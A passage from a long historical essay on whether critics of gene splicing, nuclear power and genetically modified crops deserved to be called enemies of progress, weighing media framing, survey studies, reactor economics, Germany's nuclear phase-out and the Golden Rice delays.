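Around Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary in 2025, some historians and scientists thought the meeting had been too narrow rather than too fearful. In *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Matthew Cobb pointed out that it had neglected biological weapons. The omission is surprising because the treaty banning such weapons came into force a month later. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) marked both anniversaries in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA as a student, told The Harvard Crimson that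 the fear had been "overblown and under blown at the same time", because nearly everyone had worried about accidents and ignored deliberate misuse. Baltimore, who had once chafed at the Cambridge rules, told Distillations that "things would have been a lot worse had we not done what we did".

Scheffler, in a history of what happened next around Boston, found that the first biotechnology companies took local rules very seriously and that some came to prefer them. Krimsky had thought that the national trend towards looser rules quickly overtook the local debates. When the Swiss-based Biogen was looking for an American site in 1980, one of its executives noted that Cambridge had stricter rules than other places but that "the battle [...] has been fought" there, while neighbouring towns were still unpredictable. Biogen needed to be near Harvard and MIT, which limited its choice. In California,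 Genentech and Cetus went to towns where they expected less regulation.

Late in 1980 another company, the Genetics Institute, wanted to open a laboratory in Somerville, which borders Cambridge and had no rules on recombinant DNA. In a letter to the city, the company blamed the old safety fears on headline-seeking politicians and "left wing radicals who wanted to exploit the issues for Marxist reasons". One of its founders, the Harvard biologist Mark Ptashne, offered to swallow anything the laboratory made. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan and were not reassured. An alderman asked the scientists how they thought people in Somerville felt about something that had frightened scientists themselves five years before. The city refused the company a permit and seemed ready to ban the research, so the company tried Boston, where it met more protests. It settled in Cambridge in 1982.

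## Nuclear power: the promise of progress against accidents and cost

The biologists who wanted to splice genes had largely got their way by 1980. American supporters of nuclear power started with more advantages than the biologists had. They had the backing of a government agency that promoted reactors, some of the country's largest companies and most scientists. They also promised progress in a simple form, cheap electricity for everyone. Yet by the mid-1980s no utility would order a reactor, and most Americans opposed building more.

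Utilities' orders for new reactors nearly stopped in 1975, before the industry lost public support and four years before the accident at Three Mile Island. The insults aimed at safety advocates are mostly about the later loss of public support, so they can't explain the earlier fall in orders.

### The progress frame

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that Americans' children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". A Disney children's book soon afterwards called the atom "our friend". Pope writes in *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* that nuclear power never achieved what its boosters promised, but for about twenty years few people publicly doubted that it would.

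In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani traced the argument from 1945 to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. They sampled television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns from periods when an event had prompted public discussion of nuclear power. They sorted this material by how it framed the issue and compared it with opinion polls.

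| Frame | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Progress | A society that wants growth must develop nuclear power |
| Energy independence | Reactors free the country from foreign oil producers |
| Public accountability | Companies run reactors for profit and don't answer to the public |
| Not cost effective | Nuclear power is a bad buy compared with the alternatives |
| Soft paths | Conservation and small-scale renewable energy suit a better way of life |
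| Runaway technology | People have made something they can no longer control |
| Devil's bargain | The benefits are real, but a terrible price will come due |

In the progress frame, nuclear power was a test of "society's commitment to technological development and economic growth". Gamson and Modigliani also summarised the frame's implication that opponents were "nervous Nellies" and "nuclear Luddites" with an irrational fear of change. They wrote this summary themselves to capture a way of talking, rather than quoting any one supporter.

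In October 1966, fuel partly melted in the Enrico Fermi reactor near Detroit, and the press took little notice. Journalists then framed nuclear power almost entirely as progress, and in that frame an accident would look like a technical setback. By 1979 they had other frames, and after Three Mile Island the main ones were public accountability and runaway technology, as Big Think's *Going Nuclear* recounts. *Time* put the reactor on its cover with the headline "Nuclear Nightmare", and reporters looked for construction flaws and incompetent managers at other plants. Chernobyl strengthened both frames.

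Someone who thinks a company has cut corners can ask for inspectors, but a person who believes the technology has escaped human control may see no point in asking for anything. Gamson and Modigliani found a good deal of resignation and gallows humour in the runaway frame. They did not claim that the media had turned the public against nuclear power, since journalists also respond to what their readers already think.

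The Los Angeles Times (1994) quotes the sociologist Allan Mazur as writing that public opposition to risky technologies "rises and falls with the volume of reporting". If the volume alone has this effect, even a reassuring article about a reactor might do the industry some harm.

### "Nuclear phobia"

Some supporters of nuclear power thought its opponents needed treatment. Robert DuPont, a psychiatrist who ran a phobia clinic in Maryland, became interested when a journalist asked him to watch 13 hours of television news about nuclear power, broadcast over 11 years. He told Frontline's *Dr. Robert DuPont* that the coverage was "basically a 'what if' story", about disasters that had almost happened or might happen. In 1980 the Media Institute in Washington published his report as *Nuclear Phobia*. Four years later the US Energy Department agreed to pay him $85,000 to see whether people could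 overcome their fear of nuclear power, according to *Nuclear fear a phobia* (1984) in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper. He called the fear "widespread, irrational, and aggressively exploited by the political opposition to nuclear electricity".

DuPont also accused the movement's activists of opposing progress in general, telling Frontline that "they really aren't anti-nuclear. They're much more anti-technology." He thought they had chosen nuclear power as a target because it attracted cameras and the public already feared it.

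DuPont gave four reasons for the public's fear: people imagine a single catastrophe, somebody else controls the risk, the technology is unfamiliar, and people don't think they need it. These reasons are a sensible explanation of why people fear flying more than driving, but they don't show that the fear of reactors was excessive. To argue that it was, DuPont relied on the industry's safety record, which he called outstanding. Safety engineers also have to ask "what if", preferably before anyone has been killed.

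DuPont's proposed cure for public fear has a similar weakness. He wanted to make reactors familiar, ideally by building them in the middle of big cities. But he also said that familiarity removes fear however great the danger, citing 55 million American smokers. So familiarity would have calmed the public whether or not the reactors were safe. It had also made plant staff less careful. DuPont said they were so unafraid that managers had to threaten to fire them to make them complete their safety checks.

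His suspicion that some of the fear had little to do with power stations has better support. The historian Spencer Weart, writing in the International Atomic Energy Agency's magazine, the IAEA Bulletin (1991), found images of exploding planets from the beginning of the twentieth century, decades before anyone discovered nuclear fission. The excitement is just as old. When the chemist Frederick Soddy realised in 1901 that radioactivity turns one element into another, he felt "something greater than joy".

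### What the opponents wanted

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at MIT, asked for safer reactors. In the early 1970s its members questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so if a pipe breaks, the emergency system has to flood the core with water before the fuel melts. The group argued that nobody had properly tested these systems. Hearings that began in 1972 revealed that some of the government's own experts also had doubts, and the Atomic Energy Commission tightened its requirements.

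According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Nuclear Power in America* (1985), pumps in the cooling system at Three Mile Island stopped and backup pumps switched on, but the water couldn't get through because someone had shut two valves two days before. The emergency system then dumped tons of water onto the core, as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and turned off vital emergency pumps. Henry Fairlie, a British journalist quoted in the Los Angeles Times, later wrote that "the fail-safe system worked" and that there had been "a scare, but no disaster". There was no disaster outside the plant, but about half the core melted.

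Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, three engineers who resigned from General Electric's nuclear division in February 1976, are harder to classify. They had decades of experience building reactors between them, and Bridenbaugh had been working on weaknesses in one of the company's containment designs. They went on to campaign for a Californian ballot measure that would have let reactors keep running only if the state legislature was satisfied about safety and waste. Formally, the measure only set conditions, but Minor's resignation letter described reactors as a danger to all life on the planet, and a supporter of nuclear power could fairly suspect that no safety system would have satisfied him. Even so, it would have been strange to call any of these engineers afraid of technology.

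Other groups wanted no reactors at all. The Clamshell Alliance opposed the plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, where police arrested more than 1,400 people at an occupation in 1977. It wanted to stop nuclear construction everywhere and replace it with conservation and renewable energy. Critics could accurately call its members enemies of nuclear power, but the members wanted more solar panels, which were a newer technology than reactors.

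Supporters had some reason to lump these groups together. Campaigners who demanded better safety systems at licensing hearings could also delay a plant until its owner gave up, and some of them backed ballot measures for moratoria. A utility facing repeated lawsuits might not care whether the plaintiffs objected to a plant's safety systems or to nuclear power itself.

### What the opponents knew

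If phobia or ignorance explained the opposition, opponents should have been more anxious or less informed than supporters. Levi and Holder (1986), in *Nuclear Power*, asked 210 students about the Diablo Canyon plant in California to test whether opposition came from phobic thinking or from a wider concern for the environment. Students were less willing to accept nuclear plants if they were more environmentalist, and more willing if they believed the experts' safety evaluations.

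Levi and Holder (1988), in *Psychological Factors in the Nuclear Power Controversy*, surveyed 289 undergraduates at a university near a nuclear plant. Supporters and opponents were equally knowledgeable about nuclear power, and they did not differ on the emotional measures. Opponents were more afraid of safety problems at the plant. Supporters were more likely to believe government and industry officials and to trust them to protect the public.

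The students were young, and people may come to distrust officials because they already dislike reactors. But it makes sense that people who know the same facts would disagree about nuclear power if they differ in how much they trust officials. Someone can understand how a backup pump works and still not know whether anyone has left its valves shut. They have to rely on the people who run the plant for that, and this reliance is the subject of the public accountability frame.

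Education doesn't seem to resolve the disagreement either. *Nuclear Cognition* (2022), a report from the Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power, describes how American attitudes divided along cultural lines in the 1970s. The two sides were further apart among people with more education and more interest in politics.

Experts supported nuclear power more than the public did. Around 1980 the political scientists Stanley Rothman and S. Robert Lichter surveyed American scientists and found that about nine in ten wanted to keep developing it, with the strongest support among nuclear specialists. Cohen and Lichter, in *Nuclear Power* (1983), complained that most experts had stayed in favour while the public turned against it and "nonexperts" took over the decisions. However, more than a third of the scientists in the survey wanted development to proceed slowly, so many experts also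 wanted caution.

Rothman and Lichter also surveyed journalists, public-interest activists and other elites. They argued in 1987 that people on the left used nuclear power as a surrogate issue to express a broader hostility to American business and government. Aaron Wildavsky's theory of risk predicts the same pattern. Their work is the best evidence for DuPont's claim that the activists had other targets, but people can dislike utility companies without disliking technology.

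### The orders stopped first

American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and 28 in 1974. From 1975 to 1978 they ordered only 13, none of which produced electricity, and then they ordered no more for decades. Orders collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island, so neither the accident nor the frames that took over in the news afterwards can have started the collapse.

Slower growth in demand was probably the largest cause. Before the oil crisis of 1973, Americans' use of electricity had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, a rate that doubles it in ten years. The growth rate then fell by more than half, and utilities found that they had ordered more power stations than they would need. They cancelled coal plants as well as nuclear ones.

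Reactors also became much more expensive, partly because of how utilities paid for them. Suppose a reactor needs $1 billion of labour and materials, spread evenly over construction. If construction takes six years and the utility borrows at 6 per cent, it owes about $1.2 billion when the reactor starts. If construction takes twelve years and the rate is 12 per cent, it owes more than $2.1 billion for the same reactor, and another year's delay would add about $250 million. Some of the higher rate only makes up for inflation, but the utility earns nothing from the reactor until it is running.

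This arithmetic makes it hard to separate the opponents' influence from the economy's. A lawsuit that delayed construction for a year cost a utility far more at 1980 interest rates than at 1965 rates. New safety rules caused similar delays if they forced builders to redo finished work. DuPont thought the opponents had won this way. He believed that most of the cost of nuclear power came from protecting the public, and that fear kept raising that cost until nobody could afford a reactor.

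This is partly true, but the early prices were misleading. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* describes how General Electric sold reactors at a fixed price in the 1960s, expecting to lose money on them until the market grew. Jersey Central Power and Light's December 1963 order for Oyster Creek, which helped start the boom, was priced this way. Part of the later increase came from manufacturers charging what reactors really cost. Management also made a difference. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reviewed the industry in 1984 and wrote that some plants were very successful and produced cheap electricity, while others, such as Zimmer and Marble Hill, typified the industry's difficulties. Many of the successful plants were older and had been cheaper to build, but safety rules alone can't explain why some utilities did so much worse than others under the same regulator.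 OTA concluded that nuclear power was for the moment "an option that no electric utility would seriously consider".

Cohen and Lichter thought the main reason for the decline was that activists, worried citizens and the media had taken over from professionals. That may help explain why utilities abandoned some half-built plants after 1979, and why nobody tried again when interest rates fell. It doesn't explain why the professionals had stopped buying reactors by 1975, when they were still in charge.

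Supporters of nuclear power had promised cheap electricity from plants that would not have serious accidents. By 1980 the public had seen high costs and the accident at Three Mile Island. Calling opponents Luddites could not fix that problem, though it might have worked better if the reactors had been cheap.

### The deaths from other fuels

Supporters of nuclear power were nevertheless right that it causes far fewer deaths than fossil fuels for the same amount of electricity. Our World in Data's *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026) compares deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour, roughly the electricity 150,000 Europeans use in a year. The rate is about 25 for coal, 18 for oil, 3 for natural gas and 0.03 for nuclear power. Wind and solar power are about as safe as nuclear.

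The figures for fossil fuels come from a 2007 study, and a modern coal plant with good filters kills fewer people. The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima, but only a few hundred deaths from Chernobyl, and some estimates of the eventual cancer deaths are as high as 60,000. Adding 60,000 deaths would not change the ranking. The world's reactors have produced around 100,000 terawatt-hours, so the nuclear rate would rise by 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, and coal's would still be about forty times higher.

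Kharecha and Hansen calculated in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013) that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution worldwide. They assumed that fossil fuels would otherwise have supplied the electricity, a reasonable assumption for most of the period.

On these figures, a large reactor that replaces coal saves something like 200 lives a year. American utilities cancelled about a hundred reactors, but they cancelled many of them because nobody needed the electricity, and those reactors wouldn't have replaced any coal. The protesters are responsible only for the reactors that utilities would have finished and run in place of coal plants without the protests, and nobody knows how many of those there were.

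### Germany's closures

Germany is a clearer case, because its government closed working reactors for political reasons. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, about 250,000 Germans protested against nuclear power, and the government shut eight of the country's 17 reactors almost immediately. It closed the last three in April 2023.

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2020), Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated the effect of the ten reactor closures up to 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from the electricity market and used it to predict what each power plant would have generated if the reactors had stayed open. The closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year, of which hard coal replaced 28.5, imports 10.2 and gas 8.3. Using published estimates of the harm from each plant's pollution, some of them from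 a campaign against coal, they put the extra deaths at more than 1,100 a year. They estimated the total cost at $12.2 billion a year, and the benefit from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents at about $0.2 billion.

Jarvis and colleagues checked the result by a second method, using readings from pollution monitors near the plants. By this method, the closures caused about 540 deaths a year, at a cost of $4.3 billion instead of $8.7 billion. They prefer the higher figure because the second method leaves out some pollutants and counts only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant.

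The main objection is that renewable energy filled the gap. Graichen and Hein (2021), in *10 years after Fukushima*, slides from the think tank Agora Energiewende, pointed out that between 2010 and 2020 nuclear generation fell by 76 terawatt-hours while renewable generation grew by 150 terawatt-hours. Ramana and Delumeau (2020) said the claim that Germany had replaced nuclear power with coal was misleading, since it had been reducing both. These figures are correct, but they compare Germany with its own past. If the reactors had stayed open, the new wind and solar farms could have replaced coal instead. Graichen and Hein concede that coal power would then have fallen sooner.

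They add, however, that renewables might not have grown so fast without the closures. Jarvis and colleagues tested this by assuming that the closures caused 30 terawatt-hours of the growth, the amount by which Germany raised its target for 2020. This reduced the annual cost only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. If each further terawatt-hour reduced the cost by the same amount, the closures would have to have caused about 200 terawatt-hours of growth to pay for themselves, which is more than renewables grew over the decade. A defender of the anti-nuclear movement could still say that it had been promoting wind and solar power since the 1970s and had influence long before 2011, but that would be an argument for the movement rather than for closing the reactors.

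Jarvis and colleagues calculated that Germany's nuclear closures would break even only if the chance of a Fukushima-sized accident there over 21 years were about one in three. One pessimistic study they cite gives even odds of such an accident somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 per cent of the world's reactors, so its share of that risk over the same period was about 1 per cent at most. Even so, 81 per cent of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey.

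Some opponents of nuclear power did a great deal of harm, as the people who call them enemies of progress have always said, but the harm doesn't show why they opposed it. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues, 2026), a report for the pro-nuclear campaign WePlanet and the Anthropocene Institute, estimates that all 17 reactor closures had caused about 24,000 deaths by March 2026. It traces the German anti-nuclear movement to nineteenth-century Romantics who distrusted industry, and describes "a lasting anti-technology current". But it also blames coal-mining unions, politicians from mining districts and a nuclear company that tried to cover up a problem at its reactor after Chernobyl, none of whom had to distrust technology to act as they did.

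Núñez-Mujica and colleagues also exaggerate in the other direction. They write that 24,000 is about six times even the most pessimistic estimates of the death toll from Chernobyl. It is six times a widely quoted estimate of 4,000, but other estimates are much higher.

### Who is backward now

Supporters of nuclear power, who in the 1970s accused environmentalists of holding back economic growth, now cite climate change to accuse them of damaging the environment. Michael Shellenberger, an American campaigner for nuclear power, has called sceptics "enemies of the earth", according to The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate*. Others still explain opposition much as DuPont did. The same article quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker on the public's "unfounded fears" and Mark Lynas, one of the writers of the WePlanet report, on "conspiratorial thinking".

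In a doctoral dissertation, Ainsworth (2026) traces how nuclear power, once associated with catastrophe, came to be seen as necessary for cutting carbon emissions. Unlike "Luddite", the new insult contains a claim that can be checked against the German figures. The claim holds up fairly well when applied to the closure of working reactors, but less well when applied to people who would keep old reactors running and spend new money on wind and solar power because they are cheaper.

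Demand for electricity from AI data centres has revived nuclear power's older promise of growth. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner planned to restart. That reactor had run for decades after the accident and closed in 2019 because it was losing money. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for many more reactors, partly to power AI and partly to free the country from dependence on its rivals. These reasons match the progress and energy independence frames that Gamson and Modigliani described. In the order, Trump also accused the government's own safety agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, of trying to protect Americans from remote risks without regard to the cost, an accusation made mostly against protesters in the 1980s.

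Cost may again matter more than the accusation that safety advocates are enemies of progress. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) ranks public opposition among the most important obstacles to new American plants, but treats overcoming it as necessary, not sufficient. Companies would also have to build reactors without the cost overruns of the 1970s and 1980s. Restarting a closed reactor, as at Three Mile Island, avoids most of that problem, but very few are in good enough condition to restart.

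## Genetically modified crops: opponents called anti-science

American utilities lost interest in nuclear reactors and stopped ordering them, but American farmers were eager to buy genetically modified (GM) crops. By 2000 they were planting them on more than half of the country's soya fields. In 2018 the United States had over 70 million hectares of GM crops, while the European Union had only about 0.1 million. Many scientists blame the gap on campaigners who reject science. People who accuse GM opponents of resisting progress usually call them "anti-science", and the label is more accurate here than it was for most critics of gene splicing or nuclear power.

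### Rifkin goes to court

Jeremy Rifkin, whose supporters had unfurled a banner at the 1977 forum on recombinant DNA, became the best-known early opponent. In 1983 his Foundation on Economic Trends sued the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for approving an outdoor test by Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, plant scientists at the University of California, Berkeley. Some common bacteria make a protein that helps ice form on leaves. Lindow and Panopoulos had deleted the gene for that protein and wanted to spray the altered bacteria on potato plants to keep the ordinary ones away.

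Rifkin argued that the NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects, as the law required. Judge John Sirica stopped the test in May 1984. In February 1985 an appeals court agreed that the NIH had hardly considered what would happen if the bacteria spread, but it lifted Sirica's wider ban on approving other outdoor tests. Researchers sprayed strawberries and potatoes in April 1987, about three years after Sirica's order. The bacteria gave some protection from frost, and nobody found any harm.

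In his 1983 book *Algeny*, Rifkin asked whether people should give up genetic engineering altogether. The evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould, reviewing it in *Discover*, called it "a cleverly constructed tract of anti-intellectual propaganda masquerading as scholarship" and gave examples of how Rifkin had misrepresented evolutionary theory. But Gould also wrote that he shared Rifkin's wish to respect the integrity of evolutionary lineages, and thought it a shame that such a bad book had made the case.

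*Time* later called Rifkin the most hated man in science. He opposed genetic engineering but not new technology in general. He went on to promote hydrogen energy and a method of plant breeding that uses DNA tests to choose which plants to cross.

### Europe turns, 1996–99

Rifkin's lawsuits made little impression on Europeans, most of whom had barely heard of GM crops in the 1980s. The European Community adopted rules for approving the crops in 1990. According to *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001), the introduction of GM foods seemed likely to go smoothly until 1996.

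In March 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. Ministers had said for years that British beef was safe. BSE was unrelated to genetic engineering, but when the first cargoes of American GM soya arrived that autumn, mixed with ordinary soya, officials said that this was safe too.

Opposition to GM food grew quickly in Europe between 1996 and 1999. Among people with a definite view in the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, it rose from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece, from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from a third to about half in Britain. Most other countries had double-digit increases, but opposition hardly changed in Austria, where it was already among the highest. *Biotechnology and the European public* reported in 2000 that Europeans had continued to support medical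 and environmental uses of biotechnology over the same period. If they had turned against science as a whole, they would presumably have turned against those uses too.

Shops reacted faster than the European Union. The British chain Iceland announced in March 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand food, and within about a year the other big British supermarkets had made similar promises. Manufacturers changed their recipes to keep the shops' business. Some governments had already banned GM crops that the EU had approved. The EU stopped approving new GM crops after April 1998, and in June 1999 five governments said they would block any more until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Approvals resumed in 2004, after the EU adopted such rules.

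The opponents had little evidence that GM food was harmful. In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist in Scotland, said on television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats. The Royal Society reviewed the work and found it badly flawed. By then much of the press was using the phrase "Frankenstein food".

### Lynas, the laureates and the rice

Mark Lynas, a British environmental writer, tore up GM crops in the 1990s and apologised for it at a farming conference in Oxford in January 2013. He said he had assumed that GM crops would increase the use of chemicals and benefit only big companies, then read the research and found that these beliefs were "green urban myths". He called the campaign he had belonged to "explicitly an anti-science movement".

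Other campaigners said Lynas had exaggerated his own importance, and his reasons were not necessarily everyone else's. But he is a useful witness because he was describing how he and his friends had behaved. The evidence also supports him on safety. *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) quotes the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which lists the World Health Organization and Britain's Royal Society among the bodies that consider eating GM ingredients no riskier than eating conventional ones. In a 2015 survey, 88 per cent of the association's members thought GM food safe to eat, compared with 37 per cent of the American public. This was the largest gap between scientists and the public on any question in the survey, including those on climate change and evolution.

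In June 2016 more than a hundred Nobel laureates published a letter telling Greenpeace to end its campaign against GM crops, especially Golden Rice. They wrote that opposition "based on emotion and dogma contradicted by data must be stopped", and asked how many poor people had to die before the world considered this a crime against humanity.

Golden Rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds children and makes them more likely to die of infections, mostly in places where families eat little besides rice or another staple. The Swiss-based plant scientist Ingo Potrykus and his German colleague Peter Beyer announced the rice in 2000. Unlike GM soya, it came from public researchers who meant it for poor people, so objections to corporate profits had less force.

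In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because it had not introduced the rice.

A government that can't easily reverse a decision, and expects to learn more, may have good reason to wait. Wesseler and Zilberman used this reasoning to infer how large the Indian government must have thought the drawbacks of Golden Rice were if it preferred waiting to approving a crop with such large health benefits. They estimated at least $199 million a year, and took this figure as a sign of the opponents' power.

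The calculation assumes that a usable rice was ready in the early 2000s and that official approval was the main thing missing. It also assumes that Indian farmers would have grown the rice and that families short of vitamin A would have eaten it. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the opponents are responsible for fewer of the lost years, and if no usable rice was ready, they may be responsible for hardly any.

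### Why the rice was late

Glenn Davis Stone, an anthropologist, and Dominic Glover, who studies agricultural technology, think the first assumption is wrong. In *Disembedding grain* (2017) they argued that Golden Rice was late because breeders had not yet produced a variety that farmers would want. The original version contained only about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram. In 2005 researchers at Syngenta reported a version with up to 37 micrograms, but breeders still had to cross the trait into varieties suited to Asian fields. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute, a partner in the Philippine project, said its Golden Rice yielded less on average than the local varieties farmers preferred.

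The developers later switched to plants with the new genes at a different place in the rice's DNA, a version no government could have approved in 2002. They applied to the Philippine authorities in February 2017 for permission to use this rice as food.

Stone and Glover also pointed out that vitamin A deficiency among young Filipino children had fallen from about 40 per cent in 2003 to 15 per cent in 2008 without Golden Rice. Other programmes, such as handing out vitamin capsules, seem to have caused much of the decline. This reduces the number of lives the rice could have saved there, though it could still have saved some.

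Potrykus has a reasonable answer. Regulators require separate safety data for each insertion of new genes, so developers have to commit early to one insertion and may discover its faults years later. He thinks this delayed the project a great deal. Campaigners had pressed for strict rules, so they may have caused some of the delay without blocking any applications. Some opponents also took direct action. In August 2013 protesters in the Philippines pulled up a field trial, although other trial sites survived and the developers said it had not set them back much.

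Stone and Glover's account explains most of the delay up to 2017. Wesseler and Zilberman's figure is better read as an estimate of what Golden Rice would have been worth to India if it had worked and been popular.

### The court in Manila

The opponents' part in the delay is much clearer after 2017. The Philippines permitted commercial growing of Golden Rice in 2021. *PhilRice Calls for Reversal of Court Decision on Golden Rice*, from ISAAA, which promotes GM crops, also lists approvals from food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States. In October 2022 the farmers' network MASIPAG, Greenpeace and others asked the courts to stop both Golden Rice and a GM aubergine that resists an insect pest.

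On 17 April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals (2024) revoked the permit for the rice and halted work on the aubergine. The judges invoked the precautionary principle and said the crops had to stay out of the fields until the agencies submitted proof of safety and of compliance with the law. They did not find that either crop had harmed anybody.

Most of their specific criticisms concerned the regulators. The committee that assessed the rice's field trial had to include a local elected official, but it had no member serving in that role when the developers applied in 2017. The developers added one in 2019, two months after receiving the permit. The judges held that this invalidated the trial permit, and with it the commercial permit that depended on the trial. A supporter of the rice could fairly say that a technicality had very large consequences.

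The complaint about monitoring had more substance. When judges asked how the agencies would notice if people fell ill, officials said that they read the scientific literature and that people could complain through a website. A scientist from the rice institute told the judges that Golden Rice needed no label because it was yellow. One witness described "sige-sige", a maize that farmers had bred by crossing a regulated GM variety with a local one that people eat. It had spread among poor communities in Mindanao without a permit, and the witness said the authorities had heard about it and done nothing.

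The ruling also blocked new applications for any GM crop. The winning side asked the judges to change this part because the country's livestock depend on imported GM maize and soya, according to the Inquirer's *CA: Only Bt eggplant, Golden Rice covered by ruling banning GMOs*. The request suggests that they did not oppose GM food in all circumstances. In August 2024 the court limited its order to Bt eggplant and Golden Rice.

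The Philippine Rice Research Institute appealed to the Supreme Court that autumn, as Arcalas (2024) reported in *Lift ban on Golden Rice, High Court urged*. No decision on the appeal was known by December 2026. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that the government approved another GM rice, with extra iron and zinc, in April 2026. It also describes a biotechnology seminar and seed plant visit that ISAAA and an industry association held for Philippine judges.

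MASIPAG wants the new rice suspended. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports that the group asked for the safety documents and better rules, both of which the government could provide. The group also said that GM seeds belong to corporations and trap farmers in debt, although two public institutes developed this rice. Finally, it argued that poor nutrition comes from poverty and low wages, which call for social reform rather than "techno-fixes". Feeding trials and field tests can't answer that last objection, because it isn't about whether the rice is safe.

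### Would anything change their minds?

Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin wanted to know how many opponents would refuse GM food whatever the evidence. In 2013 they surveyed a sample of Americans representative in age, sex and income, and kept 859 who passed attention checks. They asked whether people opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and whether it should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks".

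After leaving out people whose answers contradicted each other, Scott and colleagues found that 64 per cent opposed genetic modification. Of these opponents, 71 per cent agreed with the statement about prohibiting it, and the researchers called them absolutists. Absolutists also felt more disgust when they imagined somebody eating GM tomatoes, apples, tuna or milk, averaging 5.5 across the four foods on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 4.4 for other opponents and 2.6 for supporters.

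In a pilot study, some people rated ten arguments for GM food, including one about preventing blindness, before answering. In this group, 29 per cent were absolutists, compared with 35 per cent of those who answered first. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Absolutism was even more common in Europe. In Inbar, Scott and Rozin's *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, 93 per cent of French opponents and 87 per cent of German ones gave the absolutist answer. If these people meant what they said, showing them safety studies would be pointless, and the laureates' word "dogma" would be fair.

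There are reasons to doubt that they all meant it. The question covered animals as well as plants, so some people who would accept modified plants may have been objecting to modified animals. Scott and colleagues also asked the same questions about fishing that kills dolphins, and 72 per cent gave absolutist answers. People can give such an answer in a survey without having to act on it. Many American opponents probably eat GM maize and soya every week, as the researchers noted.

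Perceived risk also predicted support for restrictions much better than disgust did. Gray and Schein's *No Absolutism Here* (2016) therefore argued that the survey had found only "empty absolutism", a hypothetical stance of people who were really worried about harm. The original researchers, however, suspected in their own paper that disgust makes people think a food is risky. A survey taken at one moment can't show which comes first. In a later talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (2019), the original researchers reported that opposition did respond to arguments aimed at people's moral objections, so at least some absolutists could change their minds for reasons other than a safety study.

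Marris and colleagues let people say what bothered them instead of asking them to agree or disagree with a statement. Between September 1998 and October 1999, at the height of the European dispute, they held 55 discussion sessions with ordinary people in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

Participants knew little about genetics, but few of their worries rested on mistakes about it. They asked:

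- why anybody needed GM crops, and who would benefit
- who had decided to develop them
- why nobody had told shoppers before the food arrived
- whether regulators were strong enough to control large companies
- what the plan was if something went wrong, and who would answer for it

Participants mostly drew on what they knew of institutions' past behavior. They thought BSE was typical, whereas experts tended to see it as an unlucky exception that had made people irrationally suspicious. Participants also distrusted officials who denied any uncertainty. Most were ambivalent about GM crops.

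Brian Wynne helped to lead this project and had already criticized the idea that ignorance explains opposition, so it is not very surprising that its findings matched his view. Discussion groups also can't show how common a view is, and people may sound more reasonable in an evening's discussion than they would on their own.

The two sets of findings are more compatible than they appear. The survey asked people to imagine a technology with great benefits and minor risks, but people in the discussion groups doubted that the promised benefits would arrive and that anyone had looked hard enough for the risks. Someone with those doubts may agree to a ban "no matter how great the benefits" because they don't believe the person promising them. Others surely find GM food repulsive and would refuse it whatever anyone told them. Neither study shows how large each group is. To find out, a researcher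 could ask absolutists whether they would still want a ban if people they trusted had done the testing.

### Whom the label fits

Supporters of GM crops have their strongest case against campaigners who said they wanted tests and then destroyed them, as protesters did in a Philippine rice field in 2013. People who destroy a trial can't be persuaded by its result. Lynas's description of his old friends probably also fits many of the people who tore up crops in Britain.

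Calling Greenpeace "anti-science" on GM crops is harsh but defensible. In 2001 it objected that a person would have to eat several kilograms of Golden Rice a day to get enough vitamin A. That was a fair criticism of the original version, but when the 2005 version fixed most of the problem, Greenpeace raised other objections and kept its position. It has also accepted the scientific consensus on climate change while campaigning against a crop that regulators in several countries consider safe. The label "enemy of progress" is hard to reconcile with Greenpeace's campaigns for solar power.

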